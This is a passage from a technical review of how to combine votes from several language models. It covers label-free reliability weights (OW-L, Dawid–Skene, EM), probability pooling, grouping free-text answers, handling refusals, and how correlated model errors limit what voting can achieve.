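OW-L beat the unweighted vote by 1.45 percentage points on UltraFeedback, 1.05 on MMLU and 0.54 on ARMMAN. Weights can matter only where the models disagree, and on those questions alone the gains were 2.78, 3.36 and 1.16 points. Chance is unlikely to explain any of these gains. On MMLU, for example, OW-L corrected 1,821 of the unweighted vote's mistakes and introduced 659 new ones. But the older Dawid–Skene method, which also needs no labels, achieved about half to three quarters of each gain.

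Ai and colleagues write in a summary for general readers that their methods "often outperform even the strongest individual model". With these four models, that was true on UltraFeedback and ARMMAN, by about half a point each. On MMLU, GPT-4o alone was more accurate than any of the votes. If the models' errors had been independent and the reliabilities accurate, OW-L would have at least matched GPT-4o, so at least one of these conditions did not hold.

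Shared errors were common. On 13,886 of the MMLU questions, at least two of the four models chose the same wrong option. The unweighted vote was right on 17.2% of these questions and OW-L on 24.8%. The difference is about 1,050 questions, or nine tenths of OW-L's overall gain on MMLU. Ai and colleagues needed the answer key to find these questions, so nobody could use them to decide in advance when weighting is worthwhile.

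### Results across all sixteen pools

Choosing one model from each family gives 16 possible pools. On each dataset, OW-L's gain over the unweighted vote varied widely between them:

- UltraFeedback: 0.04 to 3.95 percentage points
- MMLU: 0.84 to 3.47 percentage points
- ARMMAN: −0.51 to 14.20 percentage points

OW-L beat the unweighted vote in 47 of the 48 combinations of pool and dataset, and ISP and OW-I each beat it in 46. On MMLU, twelve of the pools contained GPT-4o or Qwen2.5 14B, and in all twelve OW-L was less accurate than the better of those two models alone.

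On UltraFeedback, OW-L scored 73.66% both with the four stronger models and when the much weaker Llama 3.2 1B replaced Llama 3.1 8B. On ARMMAN, it scored 85.78% in both cases. Llama's vote therefore almost certainly had no influence on the result, and GPT-4o, Qwen2.5 14B and Phi-4 decided it. With two options, a weighted vote among three models either follows one of them or matches their unweighted vote. OW-L beat the best single model, so it can't have been following one. On these two datasets, then, weighting the four models had the same effect as dropping Llama and taking an unweighted vote of the other three. This is still useful, because OW-L identified the model to drop without using labels.

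The largest gain, 14.20 points on ARMMAN, seems to have come from following a single model. The pool consisted of Phi-4 and the weaker models from the other three families. OW-L scored 84.30% with this pool and with the three others that contained both Phi-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, whichever Qwen and Llama models were present. OW-L probably gave Phi-4 enough weight to overrule all the others. OW-I scored 68.53% with the first pool, less than the unweighted vote's 70.10%, so the two estimates don't always agree as closely as they did for the stronger models.

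Following one model is risky because another model in the pool may be more accurate. OW-L's only loss was in a pool of Qwen2.5 14B, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3.2 1B and Phi-4-mini, where it scored 74.48%. This was again exactly its score in two other pools, and the only models in all three pools were GPT-3.5 Turbo and Phi-4-mini. OW-L probably followed one of these, even though Qwen2.5 14B was right about 85% of the time.

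The surprisingly popular rule did better than the theory predicts on UltraFeedback, where it beat the unweighted vote in 15 of the 16 pools. With GPT-4o, Qwen2.5 14B, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4-mini, it scored 72.07%, ISP scored 72.09% and the unweighted vote scored 69.89%. If only agreement rates mattered, the two rules couldn't both beat the unweighted vote with four models and two options. They would break every tie in opposite ways, so their average accuracy would equal that of an unweighted vote with random tie-breaks. The models' preference for certain letters is a plausible cause. Ai and colleagues counted frequencies separately for each letter and found that the weaker models favoured some positions. When models choose A too often, both rules set a higher expected vote count for A and therefore tend to choose B in a tie. Part of ISP's gain on real data may come from correcting this bias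 rather than from identifying the better models.

Ai and colleagues also combined all eight models. OW-L again beat the unweighted vote, by 2.21 points on UltraFeedback, 1.30 on MMLU and 0.70 on ARMMAN. But on every dataset, OW-L was less accurate with all eight models than with only the four stronger ones, even though adding a model would never reduce accuracy if the weights were optimal. On MMLU, OW-L with all eight models scored 88.49%, lower than the 89.32% from an unweighted vote of the four stronger ones.

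## Voting with probabilities and with free-text answers

The weighted votes so far use one answer per model and question. But language models also assign a probability to each option of a multiple-choice question, and they often give different answers when asked the same question repeatedly. These probabilities or frequencies form the model's answer distribution. A vote that keeps only the top answer treats a model that assigns 51% to A and 49% to B the same as one that assigns 99% to A.

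Suppose two models divide their probability among three answers:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Model 2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Sum | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

An ordinary vote between the two models is tied between X and Y. Adding up their probability distributions selects Z, which neither model ranked first but both thought likely. Z gets no votes in an ordinary vote, so it can't win one with any positive weights.

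### Weights for answer distributions

Write qᵢ(k) for the probability that source i gives to answer k, or for the share of its samples that are k. The weighted sum is

S(k) = the sum over i of wᵢqᵢ(k); choose the k with the largest S(k)

If every source puts all its probability on one answer, this rule is the same as the weighted vote. Statisticians call the rule a linear opinion pool when no weight is negative.

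Rozza and colleagues show that the log-odds weights carry over to this sum. They treat each sample as a separate report under the one-coin model. If source i gives n samples and k is the true answer, the logarithm of the samples' probability is

n × [qᵢ(k) log pᵢ + (1 − qᵢ(k)) log((1 − pᵢ)/(K − 1))] = n × wᵢqᵢ(k) + a constant

Here wᵢ is the same log-odds weight as before, and the constant is the same for every k. If all sources give the same number of samples, n doesn't affect which answer wins.

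The derivation assumes that one model's samples are independent given the true answer, but they usually aren't. With fixed weights, the assumption doesn't change which answer wins, though it makes that answer look much more certain than it is.

### Nine small models and 1,560 questions

Rozza and colleagues tested the weighted sum on nine models with at most 3 billion parameters each, which is small by current standards. Their benchmark has 600 school science questions from ARC-Challenge, 600 questions from HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a text), 240 from six MMLU subjects and 120 arithmetic word problems from GSM8K. All except the GSM8K problems are multiple choice with four options.

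For the multiple-choice questions, they read the probabilities of the letters A to D from each model and drew eight samples from them without running the model again. For GSM8K, each model wrote out its reasoning and gave a final number, once without randomness and eight times with it. As in their tests of EM's starting point, they fitted the reliabilities without labels on one half of the questions and measured accuracy on the other, for ten splits. For comparison, they also estimated the reliabilities from the labels of the first half.

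| What each model contributes | Equal weights | Weights from labels | Weights without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its top answer | 63.0% | 73.0% | 72.3% |
| The most frequent of eight samples | 63.1% | 73.4% | 74.7% |
| The distribution of eight samples | 71.4% | 76.2% | 76.9% |

The best single model, Qwen2.5 3B, was right 75.0% of the time. Voting with distributions beats that under both kinds of estimated weights, but voting with top answers alone falls short of it under every choice of weights in the table.

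Rozza and colleagues attribute 8.4 points of the improvement to the distributions (63.0% to 71.4%) and 5.5 to the weights (71.4% to 76.9%). This split depends on which is added first. If the weights are added first, they contribute 9.3 points (63.0% to 72.3%) and the distributions only 4.6. The two gains probably overlap because both reduce the influence of weak models. A model that can't answer a question often spreads its probability over several options, so it has less influence on the sum even with the same weight.

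The middle row of the table is a control that uses all eight samples but keeps only the most frequent answer. With equal weights, it does no better than the top answer, so the extra samples don't explain the 8.4 points. But with label-free weights, it accounts for about half of the remaining gain. With weights from labels, the same change added only 0.4 points, so the sampled answers may have improved EM's weights more than they improved the votes.

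Labels gave no measurable advantage, although each half contained 780 labelled questions. In a paired comparison, the label-free weights were 0.6 points ahead, with a 95% interval from −0.6 to +2.0 after allowing for refitting. A large benefit from labels is therefore unlikely in this pool, though the result doesn't prove that the two are equally good.

Using distributions also mattered more than the choice of label-free estimator. When the methods used only top answers on the 1,440 multiple-choice questions, the unweighted vote scored 62.3%, ISP 68.9%, OW-L 71.3%, OW-I 71.6% and EM 72.4%. The last three are too close to rank with confidence. EM scored 76.6% with distributions, which OW-L and OW-I cannot use.

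### Where the pool beat its best member

The lead over Qwen2.5 3B was 2.0 points in a paired comparison, with a 95% interval from 0.5 to 3.6. It shrank to 1.6 points when that model could also take the most frequent of eight samples on GSM8K. Most of the lead came from a small part of the benchmark:

| | MMLU | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B alone | 72.6% | 59.8% | 80.2% | 73.7% |
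| Unweighted vote | 65.2% | 71.5% | 67.5% | 55.8% |
| Distributions, equal weights | 68.8% | 78.3% | 75.4% | 67.1% |
| Distributions, label-free weights | 74.8% | 79.8% | 80.1% | 73.9% |

GSM8K has only 8% of the questions but provides about four fifths of the lead. The unweighted vote already beat Qwen2.5 3B by almost 12 points there, and the weights added only 1.5 points to the equally weighted distributions. On HellaSwag the weights added 6.8 points, but this only brought the pool level with its best member. The weights therefore helped most where one model was clearly strongest and the others would have lowered the score.

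Asking only the best model for each of the four sources would have given 76.3%, close to the result of combining all nine. But picking those models requires labels, which show, for example, that OLMo-2 1B was the best at GSM8K (74.2%) but one of the weaker models elsewhere. When Rozza and colleagues ran EM separately for each task, which needs no labels, accuracy rose only from 76.9% to 77.3%.

They also tried every pool of three, five or seven of these models. Weighted distributions matched or beat the best member in 82% of the pools of three, 96% of the pools of five and all the pools of seven. But the pools of three were on average 0.7 points less accurate than their best member, because the losses in the other 18% were larger than the gains.

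#### True answers that lose the unweighted vote

On 60.9% of the questions, the true answer had more votes than any other. On another 33.3%, at least one model gave the true answer, but that answer tied for first place or lost.

| | True answer won outright | True answer tied or lost |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted vote | 100% | 6.2% |
| Distributions, equal weights | 96.8% | 37.2% |
| Distributions, label-free weights | 95.7% | 55.5% |

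Overruling the plurality lowered overall accuracy by about 2.6 points in the larger group and raised it by about 16.4 points in the smaller one. Rozza and colleagues tried to limit the losses by letting the weighted sum overrule the plurality only when its lead was large enough, but no threshold raised accuracy.

On the remaining 5.8% of questions, no model ranked the true answer first. An answer like Z in the two-model example could win here but almost never did, since the two groups in the table account for nearly all of the 76.9%. The distributions helped mainly by reranking answers that already had votes.

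#### Why the probabilities were too high

The E-step of EM also gives a probability for each winning answer. It averaged 0.991, although only 76.9% of the winners were right.

One cause of the overconfidence is that the formula treats eight samples as eight independent pieces of evidence. On a four-option question, a single answer from a model with 60% reliability favours that answer over any particular alternative by 4.5 to 1. If all eight samples agree, the formula multiplies eight of these ratios together, which gives odds of about 168,000 to 1. But on the multiple-choice questions, the eight samples all come from the same set of probabilities and add no new evidence. When Rozza and colleagues counted them as one report, the average probability fell to 0.917 while accuracy stayed almost the same, at 76.7%. The average is still much too high, and errors that the models share are a likely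 reason. Anyone using these probabilities to decide which answers to check would first have to correct them, normally with labelled questions.

### A weight for each model and a confidence for each answer

A confidence for each answer can show that a model knows the capital of France but is guessing about the heating value of coal coke. The model's weight can't show this because it reflects average reliability over many questions. In the weighted sum, wᵢ represents the model's record and qᵢ(k) its confidence on the current question. Both are useful because models may express confidence differently. When two models report 90% confidence, one may be right 90% of the time and the other only 70%.

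Agreement between samples is one source of confidence. *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (2026) reports that, with four samples per GSM8K problem, an answer was right 9.7% of the time when one sample gave it, 51.1% when two did and 77.8% when three did. An answer that appears once in four samples is therefore much less likely to be right than its 25% share suggests.

The probability that a model assigns to its final answer can be much less informative if the model reasons first. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that small models were almost always close to certain when they gave their answer, a single token after an average of about 600 tokens of reasoning. By then the reasoning has mostly determined the answer, so the uncertainty probably lies in which line of reasoning the model wrote. Sampling the whole response several times can reveal this uncertainty,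 but the answer token's probability can't. Agreement between samples was also unreliable on the paper's hard science questions. For one Llama model, the answers with the highest agreement were less accurate than those with the lowest.

In *Wisdom of the Machines*, Talebirad, Parsaee and colleagues (2026) asked three models to estimate prices and physical weights from photographs. Weighting each estimate by the probability of its tokens, as a measure of confidence, also showed no significant benefit over unweighted methods in an initial analysis, and they used the plain mean and median from then on.

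### Deciding which answers are the same

Multiple-choice answers agree if they have the same letter. With free text, someone has to decide which answers match before counting any votes, and mistakes at this step can change the winner.

Suppose five models are asked who was president of the United States in 1962. Three answer "John F. Kennedy", "JFK" and "President Kennedy", and the other two answer "Lyndon Johnson". A program that compares the exact text splits the correct answers into three groups of one, so Johnson wins with two votes. Splitting also distorts the models' estimated reliabilities. A model that always answers in full sentences would rarely match the others and would get a low weight even if it were always right.

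Looser matching can merge answers that conflict. *Not One Belief* (2026) describes a common grading rule that accepts any answer containing the reference answer. If the reference answer is "Edward Hopper", the rule marks "Norman Rockwell, not Edward Hopper" as correct. In a vote, the same rule would count that response as a vote for Hopper.

#### Normalisation

For numbers and formulas, a program can do most of the matching. The procedure in *When to Vote, When to Rewrite* (2026) removes differences in spacing, brackets and capital letters, then compares numbers within a small tolerance. It compares lists and matrices element by element, and rewrites equations such as x = y as x − y = 0 before checking whether they are equivalent. To handle percentages, it treats x, x/100 and 100x as possible matches. This correctly matches 0.5 with 50%, but it could also match 3 with 300.

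The method used to extract answers from free text can affect accuracy more than any weights do. *Which Answers Agree?* (2026) compared two extraction methods on the same sampled outputs of a small mathematics model on the MATH-500 benchmark. When a mathematical checker parsed each output, voting was right on 54.92% of problems. When the program instead kept only the last boxed expression, more than a third of the outputs had no usable answer and accuracy dropped to 37.36%. The difference of almost 18 points exceeds the combined gain from distributions and weights in Rozza and colleagues' experiment.

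#### Semantic clustering

Researchers often group free-text answers by meaning. *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (2025) gives the example of "The capital of France is Paris" and a chattier reply with the same content, which belong in the same group.

One method turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups answers whose embeddings are close. *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (2026) starts with every answer in its own group, repeatedly merges the two closest groups, and sets the cut-off for merging at the largest jump in distance between one merge and the next. Where responses have a separate final answer, it compares only those answers, because two correct solutions can reach the same result in different ways. *GCoT-Decoding* (2026) takes the answers one at a time and either adds each to a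 similar group or starts a new one. It then adds up the confidence of the answers in each group instead of counting them, so each answer has its own weight in the vote.

Comparing answers by their embeddings is risky when the answers differ only in a small detail. For example, "29,029 feet" and "29,002 feet" look alike but are different answers. Another language model can instead judge whether two answers mean the same thing. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites audits in which models used this way grouped answers to short factual questions with about 94% accuracy. Their most common mistake was splitting wordy refusals into separate groups.

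#### How the number of answers affects the weights

The log-odds weights all contain the same term, log(K − 1), which makes them more equal in relative terms as K grows. For models with reliabilities of 75% and 25%, the weights are 2.20 and 0 with four possible answers, but 3.93 and 1.73 with eighteen. If K is the number of distinct answers the models gave, every false split increases K and makes the result a little more like an unweighted vote. In Rozza and colleagues' experiment, the nine models together produced about 18 different numbers per GSM8K problem, which could be one reason the weights added so little there.

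#### Matching tokens

Methods that combine models during generation have a similar problem, because they must match tokens from different vocabularies. *Harnessing Consistency for Robust Test-Time LLM Ensemble* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a wrong match garbled the word "epinephrine". Its method, CORE, reduces the influence of tokens on which a model differs sharply from the unweighted average, and gives more weight to models that are confident and close to that average.

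Three of the methods that CORE was added to originally weighted the models equally, which provides an unweighted baseline. With three models, CORE raised these methods' average scores across six benchmarks by 0.5, 1.6 and 2.7 points. The method with the highest original score gained the least. Part of the benefit may therefore come from repairing bad token matches rather than from giving better models more weight.

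### Estimating reliability from free text

Once the answers are grouped, any of the earlier voting rules can count each answer as a vote for its group. Some methods use degrees of similarity between answers instead of strict groups.

In a 2024 workshop paper, *A Bayesian Approach Towards Crowdsourcing the Truths from LLMs*, Yao, Mathew and colleagues extend the Dawid–Skene model in this way. They treat each model's probability for an answer as a noisy measurement of whether the answer is true. Answers with related meanings have correlated truth values, so evidence for one also counts partly for the other. The method estimates both each model's reliability and its calibration, which is how well its stated probabilities match its actual accuracy. It therefore combines a weight for each model with a confidence for each answer. On three sets of open questions, it was better than "existing statistical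 or agentic methods" at finding true answers and declining to give false ones. The abstract doesn't list an unweighted vote among those methods, so the result doesn't show how much the weighting contributed.

#### Smoothie

Smoothie estimates each model's quality from the distances between embeddings. Guha, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Smoothie*, assume that each model's answer lies at some random distance from the true one and that the models' errors are independent. Let Eᵢ be the average squared distance between model i's answer and the truth, and Dᵢⱼ the average squared distance between the answers of models i and j. Then

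Dᵢⱼ = Eᵢ + Eⱼ

With three models, this gives

E₁ = (D₁₂ + D₁₃ − D₂₃) / 2

For example, if the three distances D₁₂, D₁₃ and D₂₃ are 5, 6 and 9, the models' distances from the truth are 1, 4 and 5, and the first model gets the highest score. This resembles calculating the reliabilities of three sources from their agreement rates, and it has the same weakness. Two models that make the same mistake are close to each other, so they appear close to the truth.

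Smoothie uses the scores to choose one model and returns that model's answer, without combining answers by vote. One version gives each model a single score for the whole task, while another estimates the scores for each question from similar questions. On a mix of three tasks that included factual questions, the second version was right 75.0% of the time with five models, compared with 73.2% for the best single model. Choosing one model for a whole task was less dependable. On the factual questions of TriviaQA, it was right 68.3% of the time with the same five models, compared with 59.3% for a random choice of model. With four smaller models, it was right 32.1% of the time, slightly worse than the 32.7% for a random choice.

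Guha and colleagues didn't include an unweighted vote in their main comparisons, but Rozza and colleagues tested one alongside Smoothie on their own benchmark. The version of Smoothie with one score per model reached 66.3% and the other version 64.2%, compared with 63.0% for the unweighted vote and 75.0% for the best single model. But more than 90% of the benchmark's questions were multiple-choice, and Smoothie is meant for longer text, where distances between embeddings carry more information.

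#### Scalable Consistency Ensembles

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SCE*, used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM 2, all now old. Each model answered every question five times. GPT-3.5 then compared all 15 responses in a single prompt and counted how many others had the same meaning as each one. Finally, a model merged the responses with the highest counts into one answer.

The counting step is itself an unweighted vote, since every response counts equally. Zhang and colleagues compared SCE only with single models, which had the same five samples each:

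| | HotpotQA | NQ-Open | Prime numbers | US senators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 48.0% | 69.6% | 44.4% | 31.0% |
| GPT-4 | 70.8% | 81.6% | 41.8% | 3.8% |
| PaLM 2 | 65.6% | 72.8% | 24.2% | 16.9% |
| SCE | 77.2% | 85.7% | 62.8% | 24.0% |

SCE beat every individual model on three of the four tests, although the final merging step may have contributed to the result. GPT-4 also graded the answers, so some marks could be wrong.

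The last test asked whether a given state ever had a senator who attended a given college, and the right answer was always no. GPT-4 and PaLM 2 outvoted GPT-3.5, which was the best of the three. Weights based on agreement would probably have made the result worse rather than correcting it. All three models were right less than a third of the time on a yes-or-no question, so the estimates would probably have settled on the mirror-image solution described earlier.

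### Voting on claims and reasoning steps

A long answer can be right about a person's birthplace and wrong about the year of birth. Grouping whole answers would hide this, so some methods split each answer into separate claims.

*EdgeJury* (2026) checks each claim in a final answer against the answers that several small models gave earlier. It labels a claim "contradicted" if any of those answers contradicts it, however many support it. It labels a claim "consistent" if none contradicts it and at least three support it, and "uncertain" otherwise. All models have the same influence, but this is closer to a veto than to a vote, since one mistaken model can cast doubt on a claim that the rest support. The labels can warn a reader, but they don't change the answer, so they can't make it more accurate by themselves.

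In *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (2026), two models from different families rate how strongly the evidence contradicts each claim in a news summary, on a scale from 0 to 1. The method averages the two ratings without weights and revises the claim if the average is too high. With only two models, a plain average doesn't show which one to believe when they disagree.

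*Reasoning Consensus* (Parulekar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) merges equivalent reasoning steps from different models and weights each step by the number of the models' reasoning chains that contain it. Across seven benchmarks, this method was right 69.4% of the time, compared with 69.0% to 70.3% for majority voting and debate between models. Weighting individual steps didn't improve accuracy, but 14 of 18 participants in a user study preferred the method's output to debate transcripts or vote counts because it shows which steps have support.

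### Counting models that give no answer

Although a refusal adds no vote, it affects both the weights and the confidence in the result.

A model's weight should depend on how often it is right when it answers. Counting refusals as mistakes would give Claude Opus 5.5 a larger weight than Gemini 4 Argon, even though the AA-Omniscience estimates suggest that an answer from Argon is more likely to be right. Rozza and colleagues leave unanswered questions out of their label-free estimates but count them as wrong in their label-based ones, which is one of several small differences between the two.

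A more serious error is to treat all missing or unreadable answers as the same answer. *Which Answers Agree?* compared this with leaving them out. On two science benchmarks with few invalid outputs, the choice changed accuracy by at most 0.3 points. On a dataset where 22.64% of outputs were invalid, it changed accuracy by up to 49.11 points, because the invalid outputs formed a large block that won many of the votes. Semantic clustering can cause the same problem if it groups several versions of "I don't know" together and that group stays in the count.

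Refusals also suggest that a question is hard, even though they don't favour any answer. *Pause and Reflect* (2026) measures confidence by the winning answer's share of the total weight, and its method can decline to answer when that share is too low. The share depends on whether the total includes models that decline. If one of nine equally weighted models answers and the rest decline, its answer has 100% of the votes cast but the support of only 11% of the pool.

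## How often models make the same mistake

The log-odds weights and most label-free estimates of reliability assume conditional independence, but the results from Walmart and MMLU suggest that real models err together more often than this assumption predicts. One cause is that some questions are harder for every model. Another is that models give the same incorrect answer. These two causes affect weighting differently.

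### Hard questions and shared misconceptions

Ai and colleagues illustrate shared difficulty with an example of two models answering two-option questions. Both models are always right on the same 70% of the questions and guess on the other 30%, so each is right 85% of the time. If their errors were independent across the whole set, both would be right on 0.85² = 72.25% of questions. The actual figure is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5² = 77.5%. On any given question, though, their errors are independent, because they guess separately on the hard ones.

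Fixed weights can still be optimal in this situation. Ai and colleagues give each question an easiness α and each model an ability βᵢ, and assume that

P(source i is right) = exp(αβᵢ) / (K − 1 + exp(αβᵢ))

With this probability, the log-odds weight is αβᵢ. A harder question shrinks every model's weight by the same factor, which doesn't change the winner. The abilities βᵢ are therefore the best weights for any mix of easy and hard questions, as long as the models err independently on each question. Difficulty must also scale every model's weight by the same factor, which wouldn't hold if one model were good at law and another at chemistry.

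Weights based on overall accuracy can misrepresent how well models do on the questions where they aren't guessing. Suppose every model guesses on half of the two-option questions, while on the other half one model is right 90% of the time and five are right 60% of the time. On that second half, the strong model should outvote the other five, because its log-odds weight is 2.20 and theirs total 2.03. But the overall accuracies are 70% and 55%, which give the strong model a weight of 0.85 and the weak models 0.20 each, or 1.00 in total, so the five weak models can outvote the strong one.

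Shared wrong answers are a bigger problem. Suppose three models form a dependence group because they run on the same base model. On 20% of two-option questions, they share a misconception and all give the wrong answer. On the rest, each is independently right 90% of the time. All three are then right on 58.3% of questions and wrong on 20.1%, so the odds that a unanimous answer is right are only 2.9 to 1. If one model dissents, they can't share a misconception on that question, and the odds that the other two are right are 9 to 1.

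If a fourth, unrelated model is added that is right 80% of the time (odds of 4 to 1), the best rule picks its answer when all three others vote against it, but picks the other answer when only two do. This rule is right 82.2% of the time. No fixed weights can reproduce it, because with positive weights a third vote always adds to an answer's total. The best weighted vote always follows the fourth model and is right 80% of the time.

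On a hard question, adding models makes the vote more likely to be right, as Condorcet argued, if the models err independently and are better than chance. But if most models share a misconception, adding more only makes the wrong answer look more certain.

### The effective number of votes

The correlation ρ between two models' errors is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the models are always wrong on the same questions. Suppose that N models all have reliability p and every pair has the same correlation. A standard formula in statistics then gives the variance of the share of models that are right on a question:

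variance = [p(1 − p)/N] × [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

The first factor is the variance for independent models, and the second is the increase due to correlation. As N grows, the variance of independent votes shrinks to zero, but that of correlated votes approaches p(1 − p)ρ. Comparing the two gives the number of independent votes that would have the same variance:

effective number of votes = N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

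Nine models whose errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.4 are equivalent to 9/4.2, or about 2.1, independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation can't raise that number above 1/ρ = 2.5.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured almost exactly this correlation. Nine now-outdated models from seven families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference label for each of the 1,000 sentence pairs was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.391, which gives 2.18 effective votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair. The unweighted vote was right on 72.0% of pairs and the best single model on 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the vote was 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points less accurate than the best model.

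The effective number of votes doesn't show why errors coincide. In the example from Ai and colleagues, difficulty alone produces a correlation of 0.41, so nine such models would also be worth about 2.1 votes. To separate the causes, Kohli sorted questions into three difficulty levels by how much people disagreed about them, and simulated independent votes within each level. The simulated vote was right about 94% of the time, 22 points above the real one. Differences in difficulty explained only 6.8% of this gap, or 13.5% with ten levels.

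The rest isn't necessarily due to shared wrong answers, because questions that are easy for people can be hard for models. But the models shared at least one bias. When all nine were wrong, "contradiction" made up 51% of their answers, although it was the right label for only 16.5% of pairs.

Correlated errors can also limit accuracy in a pool of any size. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* represents each model's performance on a question by a hidden score, which is partly common to all models and partly its own. A model is wrong if its score falls below a threshold. With two answers, unlimited models of accuracy a > ½, and a correlation of r between any two scores, even the best way of combining the votes has an error rate of

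Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − a) / √r)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The average correlation between the scores of 12 models on medical questions was 0.55. At that level, an unlimited number of models that are each right 80% of the time would still be wrong on about 13% of questions. (The correlation between hidden scores is normally higher than the correlation between the errors themselves, so r can't be used in the formula for effective votes.)

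In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) find a similar lower limit for majority voting. They also show that shared errors can change how many approvals a committee should require when wrongly accepting a case and wrongly rejecting one are not equally harmful.

### How often two wrong models agree

A more direct way to detect shared wrong answers is to look only at questions that two models both get wrong. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) did this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* for two public leaderboards with multiple-choice questions.

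| | HELM | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Same wrong answer, when both are wrong | 60% | 42% |
| Expected if wrong answers were random | 33% | 13% |

The expected rate is lower on Hugging Face because most of its questions have ten options. Almost every pair of models agreed more often than expected. On HELM, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3, which have no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed.

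Kim and colleagues then used regression to see which pairs agreed most. On Hugging Face, sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points to the agreement rate and sharing a base architecture added 7.6. On HELM, where architectures were often secret, sharing a developer added only 2.2 points, while an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy added about 5.5. More accurate models agreed more on their mistakes even when they came from different companies.

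Better models aren't necessarily wrong together on more questions, because they make fewer mistakes overall. Errors in the answer key could also contribute to the pattern. If the key is wrong, good models may all give the correct answer and be marked wrong together. Such questions make up a larger share of a good model's apparent mistakes than of a weaker model's.

#### Fifteen models on Colombian law

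Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues reported an even higher rate of agreement in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (October 2026). They gave 15 models 305 legal questions with four options each, and found that models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Random choices among three wrong options would match a third of the time. But the two figures may not be directly comparable. If the 87% is the share of failing models that chose the most common wrong option, then a question that only one model missed counts as 100% agreement.

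The unweighted vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, ten points better than the average model but worse than each of the four best. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most accurate, scored 90.5%. If the models had been just as accurate but made independent errors, their vote would have been right on more than 98% of questions.

The hardest questions show some reasons why models make the same errors. Some referred to a document that the prompt didn't include, one depended on a court ruling issued after the models were trained, and one had a faulty option that read "thirty percent (10%)". The models also tended to avoid options such as "both" and "none of the above". These problems would probably affect a new model from any developer.

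Manrique and colleagues conclude that "no unsupervised aggregation rule" recovers the correct answers lost in the vote, but they tested only the unweighted vote. Log-odds weights calculated from the accuracies would let the six best models outvote the other nine, which could change some results. Gemini 3.1 Pro would still have only a tenth of the total weight, so its correct answers would still lose when most other strong models shared a mistake.

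### The co-failure ceiling

If every model in a pool is wrong, choosing among their answers can't help. Josef Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, writes β for the share of questions on which this happens. Any vote, router or cascade that returns one of the models' answers has an accuracy of at most

1 − β

A method that selects one of the models' answers can't exceed the pool's oracle accuracy, the share of questions on which at least one model is right. If β is the share of questions that every model gets wrong, the most such a method can gain over the best single model is that model's error rate minus β. This limit holds for any choice of weights. It doesn't apply to methods that can produce a new answer, such as adding up the models' probabilities for each option, which can select an option that no model ranked first.

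Chen measured β in a market-wide pool of 67 models from 21 providers. The pool included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which were among the strongest models available in June 2026. Some tests used only part of the pool.

| | Mathematics (MATH-500) | Competitive programming | Science (GPQA-Diamond, multiple choice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 67 | 18 | 52 |
| Questions | 330 | 63 | 130 |
| Best single model | 83.6% | 82.5% | 84.6% |
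| All models wrong (β) | 5.2% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Ceiling (1 − β) | 94.8% | 92.1% | 100% |

These estimates of β are uncertain because all models failed on only 17 mathematics questions and 5 programming problems. For mathematics, the 95% interval is 3.0% to 8.1%.

#### Why pairwise correlations can't reveal the ceiling

The correlations between pairs of models don't determine β. Suppose three models are each wrong on half the questions, and the errors of any two are uncorrelated. If all three err independently, they are all wrong on 12.5% of questions. If the third model is instead wrong exactly when just one of the other two is wrong, each pair is still uncorrelated, but the three are never all wrong together. If the third model is wrong exactly when the other two are both right or both wrong, all three are wrong on 25% of questions.

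Chen tested this on MATH-500 by fitting a hidden-score model to the correlations between all pairs. It predicted that all 67 language models would be wrong on 2.3% of questions, less than half the actual 5.2%. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* found that the same kind of hidden-score model closely matched the joint errors of 12 language models. The size of the pool may explain the difference. In Chen's data, a simpler version with one common factor was accurate for pairs but underestimated β by a growing margin as he added language models. Some questions seem to be too hard for nearly every language model, and these matter most in a large pool.

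### Why oracle accuracy is out of reach

In the Colombian test, at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, 14 points more than the vote. This high oracle accuracy (the share of questions that at least one model answers correctly) does not show that the models collectively know almost everything on the test, because 15 models guessing independently among four options would reach 1 − 0.75¹⁵ = 98.7%.

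Adding a model can never lower oracle accuracy, even if the model is bad. Reaching oracle accuracy would require knowing which model to believe on every question, including those where one model has guessed correctly against 14 others. A vote can't do this, because it uses only which models gave which answers. If the same pattern of answers occurs on several questions, and the lone dissenting model is right on some and wrong on others, any fixed rule will get some of those questions wrong.

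Chen's science results depended heavily on question format. When he removed the options from 79 GPQA-Diamond questions and asked for free-text answers, there were ten (12.7%) that no model answered correctly, and the best model's accuracy fell from 91% to 77%. With the options, at least one model had answered each question correctly. The subject matter was the same, so that result probably owed a lot to guessing and to clues in the options.

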